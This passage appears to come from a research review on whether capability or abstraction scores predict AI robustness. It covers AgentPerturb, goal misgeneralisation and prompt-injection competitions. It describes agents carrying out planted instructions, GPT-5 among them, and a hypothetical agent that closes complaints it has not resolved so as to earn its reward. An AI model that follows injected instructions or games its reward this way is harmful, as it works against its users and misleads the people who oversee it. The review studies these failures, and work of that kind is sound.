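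To show that abstraction scores add information, researchers would need to predict how models perform under some distribution shift, first from a capability index that excludes abstraction tests and then from that index plus an abstraction score. The second prediction should be more accurate for models that weren't used to fit it. The models should be of similar age, so that general progress doesn't produce the result, and they should not all be variants of a few base models. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because a partial correlation of 0.3, a modest but useful addition, needs about 45 independent models to reach conventional statistical significance.

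Testing abstraction in several formats would also help. If scores on grids, letter strings and story analogies still correlated after accounting for general capability, familiarity with one format couldn't explain it. The 0.63 correlation between the two ARC versions is much weaker evidence because both use the same grid format.

Another reason for caution is that benchmark scores would look much the same under two different explanations of the general factor that Epoch AI describes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves the model everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

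The difference matters most for conditions that no developer has prepared for. A model with high scores should cope with those too in a deep world, but in a contingent world its scores would predict performance only on the kinds of task that developers had worked on. Epoch suggests testing which world is real by using a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. ARC was meant to be such a benchmark, but developers have now had years to prepare for it. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

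### Measuring what a task demands

Another way to predict performance is to describe the task in as much detail as we describe the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. One of the cognitive scales covers abstraction, which here includes forming new concepts, reasoning by analogy and generalising from examples.

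Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Written descriptions and sample questions define the levels. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, based on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get most level-3 questions right and fewer than half of the level-5 questions. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower its average score but leave its ability at about 4.3.

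Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model that has four abilities and a question that makes four demands:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model will probably fail because it falls two levels short on scale 2. If that scale is abstraction, the high score on scale 3 won't make up for the shortfall. A single capability score would wrongly predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25. The table also shows that a model with more of the second ability, or a version of the task that needs less of it, would help.

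To make forecasts, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each AI model. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard each question is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the wording of the questions. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a version of Llama trained for the task.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

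| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On known tasks, the demand ratings do no better than the trained Llama. They do better on new material, and on unseen benchmarks the word summaries do slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities from the demand ratings were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average for known tasks and 4 points for unseen benchmarks. A model's overall benchmark score gives the same forecast for every question, so it can't show which ones the model will get right, and its AUROC is 0.5.

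Abstraction does seem to help with these forecasts. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) list it among the six most useful inputs. With only those six, the AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all the inputs. But questions that demand a lot of abstraction usually demand a lot of logical reasoning and self-monitoring as well, so its place on the list doesn't show that it adds much beyond those two. Some of the accuracy comes from features that have little to do with any ability. The AUROC was 0.644 for a predictor that used only how unusual, long and guessable each question was.

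The ADeLe Team argue that their scales improve on Epoch's index because a model's profile doesn't change when other models join the comparison, and because one number can't describe uneven abilities. The profiles show differences that an overall score would hide. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved logic, abstraction and the understanding of other people's beliefs. Still, 18 scales don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities. The scales distinguish between the demands of questions, and a model that improves on one scale may usually improve on the rest.

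No one has shown with this method that ARC scores are redundant either, because none of the 20 benchmarks contains ARC puzzles. All the questions are text, and most resemble exam questions. A forecast also requires someone to rate the new questions first, which is possible for a planned use but not for an unexpected problem.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC on known tasks (0.882), but AUROC isn't a percentage of correct forecasts. On unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC fell to 0.826. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell further, from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. The leading models now reason in a similar way to o1, an early reasoning model,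 so o1's result is probably the better guide to how well the present scales would work for them.

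## Do better-scoring models hold up better when tasks or inputs change?

It once seemed clear that image classifiers with better scores also did better when their inputs changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise what a picture shows. They tested the models on pictures like those in the training data and on pictures that differed systematically from them. In most cases, a model's score on the familiar kind of picture very closely predicted its score on the different kind.

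Some of the changes were slight, such as a new set of photographs that researchers collected in the same way as the old one. Others were larger. For example, models trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018, and models trained to identify animals in photographs from some wildlife cameras had to identify them in photographs from cameras in other places. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the second score that is accounted for by a straight line predicting the second score from the first.

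| Training pictures | Changed pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | New set, collected the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | Artificial fog added | 790 | 0.990 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | New set, collected the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
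| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line fits best after a transformation called the probit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks, and changing the length of training or the number of training pictures only moved a model along it. Models often did much worse on the changed pictures, but their first score predicted how much worse.

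Breast-tissue images from different hospitals were the clearest exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy on familiar hospitals didn't show which models depended on those details. Adding random noise to the small photographs also broke the pattern.

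### Doing better than the trend predicts

When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under a shift, researchers can ask which models do better than the prediction. The difference is a model's effective robustness, a name that Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trace to work from 2020:

effective robustness = score under the shift − score the trend predicts from the ordinary score

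Suppose models that score 80% on ordinary pictures usually score 65% on changed ones, and models that score 95% usually score 86%. Model P scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 72% on changed ones, so its effective robustness is +7 points. Model Q scores 95% and 86%, the usual result, so its effective robustness is zero. But Q has the lower relative degradation, at 9.5% compared with 10% for P. The two measures can rank models differently because effective robustness compares a model only with others that have the same score on ordinary pictures.

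An abstraction score would add information only if it predicted effective robustness. It could add almost nothing on the small photographs, where the ordinary score already explains more than 99% of the variation. On the tissue images, a test that identified which of the models scoring 95% would drop to chance would be very useful. But Miller and colleagues compared scores on the same task before and after a change. Solving grid puzzles is a different task from identifying tumours, so their result gives no reason to expect ARC scores to predict accuracy on either set of tissue images.

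### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

An abstraction score would be most useful if models that coped with one change also coped with others. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether they do in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A woman is making music" follows from "A woman is playing the violin on a stage".

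They used eight datasets and three families of open models, OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM, with about 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tuned each model on 32 to 128 examples from either SNLI, which comes from image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten kinds of spoken and written English. During training, they repeatedly tested the model on new examples from the same dataset and on the seven other datasets. They had removed the sentence pairs with no clear answer, so guessing would score 50%.

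A model tends to improve on all the datasets as it learns the task, which would make nearly any two of them correlate. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that predicts the score on each shifted dataset from the ordinary score, and correlated what was left:

```
e(d, t) = s(d, t) − f_d(s_ordinary(t))

partial correlation of d1 and d2 = corr(e(d1), e(d2))

s(d, t)        = accuracy on shifted dataset d at point t in training
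s_ordinary(t)  = accuracy on the ordinary test at the same point
f_d            = the fitted curve for dataset d
```

The residual e is effective robustness, measured at many points in training. A positive partial correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one shifted dataset, it tends to do so on the other too.

A model can hold up well on one new dataset and fail on another. After training on SNLI, one version of OPT 30B scored 96.1% on the ordinary test and 86.0% on MNLI, but only 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Testing only on MNLI would have made this model look robust.

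The partial correlations show no overall pattern. The table gives the results for two pairs of datasets. RTE is a general inference test, and HANS is a test for models' reliance on simple shortcuts.

| Model | RTE and PAWS, trained on MNLI | RTE and PAWS, trained on SNLI | RTE and HANS, trained on MNLI | RTE and HANS, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
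| OPT 6.7B | 0.28 | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| OPT 13B | 0.52 | −0.26 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| OPT 30B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | −0.58 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | −0.12 | −0.75 | 0.09 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The correlation between RTE and PAWS ranges from −0.99 to 0.63, and for OPT 6.7B its sign depends on the training data. RTE and HANS are positively correlated in 15 of the 16 cases, so a few kinds of robustness may be correlated even though most aren't. Larger models didn't have consistently stronger correlations.

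Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. The OPT models scored between 46% and 51% on PAWS, about what guessing would give, so there is little reason to expect changes in those scores to match changes on another dataset. The study also covers only one type of task, and its models are small by current standards. It tracks each model over its own training, so it can't show whether a model that outperforms others under one shift will also outperform them under another.

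### Ten frontier models with faulty information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) allows that comparison with newer and much stronger models. It tested ten frontier models as agents on long, multi-step tasks. Of these tasks, 25 came from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires an agent to work across several software applications.

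For each task, they created 12 versions with one fault each. The fault was missing, irrelevant or wrong information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Every version was still solvable. In one, the notes about a company acquisition lacked a figure needed for the calculation, so the agent had to ask the user for it.

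The capability index in the table is a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. "Clean" is the score without faults, "faulty" is the average score with them, and "loss" is the relative drop in per cent.

| Model | Capability index | APEX clean | APEX faulty | APEX loss | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon faulty | Toolathlon loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
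| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
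| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 |

Every model did worse with faulty information. The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. (The second figure gives more weight to models with high clean scores. The plain average of the ten Toolathlon losses is 29.9%.)

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and lost the largest share of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started slightly lower and lost very little:

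```
DeepSeek-V4-Flash   100 × (88.0 − 47.0) / 88.0 = 46.6%
DeepSeek-V4-Pro     100 × (84.0 − 80.3) / 84.0 =  4.4%
```

The two models are one point apart on the capability index, so a bank choosing between them would have had no warning from that index or from the clean score. But on Toolathlon they lost almost the same share of their scores, with Flash slightly ahead.

Xu and colleagues conclude that clean scores predict robustness poorly. Their table supports this for APEX-Agents, where the rank correlation between clean scores and robustness is −0.13. But on Toolathlon the rank correlation is 0.77, so models with higher clean scores tended to lose a smaller share of their score. Robustness on one benchmark is also almost uncorrelated with robustness on the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Boglioni and colleagues found much the same with most of their language datasets.

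The clean scores are imprecise because each model tried each clean task only once, and one task is worth four points. If Kimi-K3 had solved two more clean tasks on APEX-Agents, its clean score would be 48, its loss would be 18.8% instead of 2.5%, and it would no longer be the most robust model there. Eight points of luck can't explain Flash's 41-point drop. On Toolathlon, the lowest-scoring models solved only three or four clean tasks, so their percentage losses are especially uncertain.

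### What ten models can't settle

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more capable models are more robust. The rank correlation between the capability index and robustness is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, and neither is statistically significant. Ten models are too few to conclude from this that capability doesn't help.

With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to pass the conventional test for significance. If the true correlation across all models were 0.4, which would be useful to know, a sample of ten would produce a significant result only about one time in five. The correlation of 0.30 on APEX-Agents is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.35 would need about 32 models to reach significance, and more if several came from the same developer, as in this sample, where three developers each account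 for two of the ten models.

There are some signs of a real link. The three models with the highest capability scores lost, on average, less than half as much as the other seven. The correlation may also be stronger than it looks, because the capability measure is crude. Xu and colleagues used the best published score for each model's family, which may come from a different effort setting than the one they tested, and errors of that kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. The Toolathlon correlation of 0.77 passes the threshold, but it is one of several that can be calculated from the same table, and the more correlations people try, the more likely one is to pass by chance.

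In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that robustness generally improves with model size. They tested 15 models from three companies, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and general research tasks. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed the names and formats the tools used. Their robustness score is the accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1.

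Most models scored close to that maximum when tools failed or formats changed. Scores were lower after rewording and varied much more between models. The newest models generally did modestly better. But Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains across all their measures of reliability over two years in which accuracy rose a lot. Those measures also include how consistent results are across repeated runs and how well a model predicts which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

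Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones when they repeated an identical task. This makes robustness harder to measure, because a model that succeeds on the original task and fails on the changed version might also have failed the original on a second try.

### Faults that give no warning

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handle technical failures well, which seems to conflict with the large losses in *AgentPerturb*. The results may differ because some faults are easier to notice than others. When a tool times out, it returns an error and the agent can try again, but a procedure document with a wrong rule looks like any other document.

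Xu and colleagues' analysis of Hunyuan-3-High supports this explanation. They altered the tools in four ways, three of which had about twenty cases each. Removing a tool lowered the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3, and replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered it by 21.1. The misdescribed tool still worked, so the agent could call it without getting an error or any other sign that the description was wrong. The groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

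Xu and colleagues also read the full records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with faulty information after solving the same task with clean information. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. It expressed passing doubt in two, and in the last it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. In 13 of the 30, its first mistake was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. It never suspected that anyone had altered its instructions, notes or tools. These runs are all failures from one model, chosen because its performance dropped so much, so they can't show how often other agents notice a fault and recover.

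ARC puzzles rarely test this kind of doubt, because a solver does best by trusting the demonstrations completely. A model could get much better at finding rules without getting better at noticing that a document is out of date. The most damaging faults also differed between benchmarks. Among the five models for which Xu and colleagues had detailed results, faults in written procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon. Asking for a missing detail is a different skill from spotting a false one, and ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't test it because their grid puzzles give the solver nobody to ask.

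### ARC scores and robustness

No published study seems to have correlated models' ARC or analogy scores with their robustness on other tasks, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest is *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which covers only ARC-style puzzles. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues trained three small language models on puzzles generated by a set of programs, each of which can produce many puzzles with the same kind of rule.

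In one experiment, they trained the models on small grids (up to 15 by 15) and tested them on new puzzles with either small or large grids. The programs were the same for both sizes. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Small grids | Large grids | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 64.5 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 90.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 76.1 |

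T5Gemma beat Qwen1.5-MoE by 11 points on small grids but solved fewer than half as many puzzles on large ones. Large grids make for long prompts, and T5Gemma can read much less text at once than Qwen3-1.7B, so it may have struggled with the length of the prompts rather than the rules of the puzzles. Models trained on large grids coped much better with the change of size. Qwen3-1.7B fell only from 65.0% to 51.4% when it moved to small grids, and T5Gemma improved from 33.9% to 45.0%. How much a model's score drops can therefore depend on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

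The number of demonstrations also changed the ranking. When it increased from one to four, the share of puzzles T5Gemma solved fell from 43.6% to 23.4%, while Qwen3-1.7B's share rose from 36.7% to 51.9%. More demonstrations should make a rule clearer, so T5Gemma's decline again suggests that it struggles with longer prompts.

All three models did far worse on the original ARC puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B, the best of them, scored up to 54.4% on new puzzles from the programs it had trained on but never more than 3.5% on the original ARC evaluation set, a relative drop of 94%. The other two models' scores dropped by 91% and 92%. Further training sometimes raised the score on familiar programs while the ARC score fell. The ARC puzzles are also harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone. But a developer who looked only at scores on familiar programs would have greatly overestimated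 what the models could do with unfamiliar rules.

ARC Prize lists public scores for matching versions of only five of the ten frontier models in *AgentPerturb*, too few for a meaningful correlation. The five include both DeepSeek models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which scored 61.3% and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Xu and colleagues ran both at maximum effort, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* confirms that Flash's 61.4% also comes from that setting. The two models lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents but nearly equal shares on Toolathlon, so we can't tell from this pair whether ARC scores are useful in general.

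ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 scores 60.4% at maximum effort, which would make it a third model at the same level, but only 12.4% at low effort. Xu and colleagues don't specify which effort setting they used, so its ARC score under their conditions could be far below 60%. Comparing abstraction scores with robustness requires measuring both at the same setting.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

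All of these studies measure whether a model still succeeds after a change. An agent can also fail by keeping its skills but using them for the wrong purpose. Rabanser and colleagues note that a consistent, robust agent can still pursue goals its user never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when it happens because the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

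The best-known example is from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

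"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could do perfectly in training with either goal. Similarly, several rules can fit all the demonstrations in an ARC puzzle. After the change, a score based on obstacles cleared would have dropped little or not at all, while a score based on coins collected would have dropped a lot.

The same thing could happen with an office agent trained to resolve customers' complaints and rewarded whenever one is marked as closed. If nearly every closed complaint in training is also a resolved one, the agent may learn to close complaints rather than resolve them. It might then handle new products, reworded requests and broken tools well, but also close complaints that it hasn't resolved. A high abstraction score would be evidence that the agent can work out new rules, but it wouldn't show which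 goal the agent had learned. Finding that out would require testing the agent on cases where closing a complaint and resolving it take different actions.

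## Are more capable models harder to manipulate?

The faults in *AgentPerturb* stayed the same whatever the agent did, but an attacker can adapt. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of manipulation attempts that make a model do what the attacker wants. A more capable model might have a lower rate because it better understands what its user wants, or a higher one because it is better at carrying out all instructions, including the attacker's.

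### A competition in prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. The models worked as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, usually without the user finding out.

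About 3.2% of the attack attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Even the lower rate isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 8 tries at 8.5%, and after 139 tries at 0.5%.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

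To see whether capability helped, Dziemian and colleagues compared the rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher science scores tended to be slightly harder to manipulate, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). A 95% interval shows which true correlations are compatible with it. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same size everywhere, adds the margin of error, and converts back:

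```
z              = artanh(−0.31)        = −0.32
standard error = 1 / √(13 − 3)        =  0.32
interval for z = −0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.32  = −0.94 to 0.30
interval for r = tanh(−0.94) to tanh(0.30) = −0.74 to 0.29
```

The competition's results are compatible with a correlation between science scores and attack success rates as low as −0.74 or as high as 0.29. A correlation of −0.74 would mean that science scores account for more than half of the variation in attack success rates, which would make them a valuable warning sign. Models with higher science scores would be slightly easier to manipulate if the correlation were 0.29. The true uncertainty is probably greater than this range, because the 13 models came from only nine developers.

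The science scores may not apply to the models as configured for the competition. Most of the scores came from Epoch AI's records, but the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of the models.

### Two more attempts to find a link

An earlier, larger competition took place in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan, which ran both competitions, reports attack success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% across the models. The 2026 range was similar, but the 2025 competition also let people attack through direct conversation with the agent, so comparing the two ranges doesn't show whether models became safer.

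More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable to attacks in 2025 too, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more resistant to attacks.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, replaced the human attackers with 56 fixed attacks planted in 40 long computing tasks. They tested 19 models and recorded 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. Across 16 of the models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. The same method as above gives an interval of −0.68 to 0.25. The 16 models exclude GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest.

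All three results suggest that more capable models are slightly harder to manipulate, but the results are not independent because some models appear in more than one of them. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tested 34 models and found that a model's size did not correlate with its security.

Another result from Nguyen and colleagues shows that comparisons between models can be misleading. Models that took more steps to finish the tasks when nobody was attacking tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, the correlation between run length and attack success was approximately zero. The models with long runs may therefore have been vulnerable for some other reason, such as how their developers trained them, rather than because longer runs gave them more chances to come across the planted instruction.

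The correlation with MMLU-Pro could have a similar explanation. Each model has only one MMLU-Pro score, so there is no within-model figure to check this against. The nearest substitute is to compare models from the same developer, which are likely to have had similar training.

### Families and training

The table lists models from the same family, with the less capable or smaller ones first.

| Family | Attack success rate (%) | Source |
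|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 1.3, 1.0, 0.5 | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Llama 3: 3B, 8B | 29.9, 22.0 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3: 12B, 27B | 18.7, 13.8 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5: 14B, 32B | 20.9, 25.7 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| GPT-5: Nano, full version | 8.4, 26.3 | Nguyen and colleagues |

The stronger model is safer in three families and less safe in the other two. In the competition, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and harder to manipulate than the older Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that capability might help within a family, but that the family and its training recipe matter more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini 8.5% of the time and against Kimi 4.8%.

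Model families differ in much more than their training against manipulation, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. Nguyen and colleagues provide a better test by comparing Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models given extra training to resist injected instructions, with the original Llama models. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller one before the extra training but less vulnerable afterwards. Greater capability may have helped it learn from the training, although two models aren't enough to establish that.

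The ranking of the models was fairly stable in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Models therefore seem to have a level of resistance to prompt injection that applies to many attacks. This resistance differs from the general capability factor, or Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked much higher.

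Resistance also depends on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 22% succeeded again. Part of that drop comes from chance, since an attack that works once often fails on a second try even when nothing has changed. Still, a model's attack success rate in one harness may poorly predict its rate in another.

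### Which safety tests merely track capability?

The link between capability and manipulation looked different in 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. If a benchmark measures only general capability, developers can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

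They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models and correlated it with the models' results on each safety benchmark. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. These are the results for robustness:

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: inference questions that earlier models got wrong | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with altered wording | 0.66 |
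| AdvGLUE++: a harder version | 0.46 |
| Three collections of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |

The first two tests mostly tracked capability. The ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 0.62, so altering them hardly changed what the test measured. More capable models tended to do worse on jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. With 26 models, only the strongest of those three correlations would reach conventional statistical significance.

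Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on naturally difficult ones, but at −0.42 with accuracy on pictures that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. The attacker's ability to adapt may explain the difference.

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks written by people, so stronger models tended to be easier to manipulate. Dziemian and colleagues found the same figure in the 2026 competition, but they correlated capability with successful attacks, so stronger models tended to be harder to manipulate. One possible reason for the reversal is that leading developers now train their best models to resist manipulation. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are also different problems, and both correlations are weak enough that chance could explain much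 of the difference.

How easily a model is manipulated also depends on the attacker's capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) used models to attack other models in more than 600 pairings and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model may therefore be safer against today's attackers but lose that advantage when attackers get better models.

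### Noticing an instruction and carrying it out

For a prompt injection to succeed, an agent has to accept the planted instruction and then manage to carry it out. Capability can affect these two steps in opposite ways:

attack success rate = chance of accepting × chance of carrying it out once accepted

Suppose a weak model accepts 40% of planted instructions but can carry out only 30% of those it accepts. Its attack success rate is 12%. A stronger model with better judgement accepts only 20%, but it can carry out 90% of those, so it does more harm, with an attack success rate of 18%.

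GPT-5 may be an example of this. After examining its runs, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, more than any other model, so a user who checked only the finished work would have noticed little wrong, even though 26.3% of the attacks succeeded.

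Their results allow a rough check across models. To measure attack success, they had another model judge whether the agent in each run had followed the planted instruction, even partially, and separately ran automatic checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file. They also recorded how often each agent completed its tasks when nobody was attacking, as a practical measure of capability. Across the 18 models with all three figures, task completion correlated at 0.07 with the judged rate and 0.46 with the rate of concrete damage. So the more capable agents were no more likely to follow the instruction, but they tended to cause concrete damage more often.

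The second correlation is just short of statistical significance, and it drops to 0.34 without Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was very competent and very vulnerable. The judging model also missed some successful attacks when Nguyen and colleagues compared its judgments with people's. But the choice of capability measure clearly matters, since higher MMLU-Pro scores had seemed to protect models slightly.

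Reasoning before acting should help with the first step, because an agent that considers where an instruction came from may notice that it conflicts with what the user asked for. In the 2026 competition, 30% of the repeated attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 when it could reason at length, and 35% when it couldn't. The true benefit may be larger, because some of those attacks were selected because they had beaten the reasoning version. In 2025, though, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly, and extra reasoning time made almost no difference to o3-mini.

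### Giving way to the user

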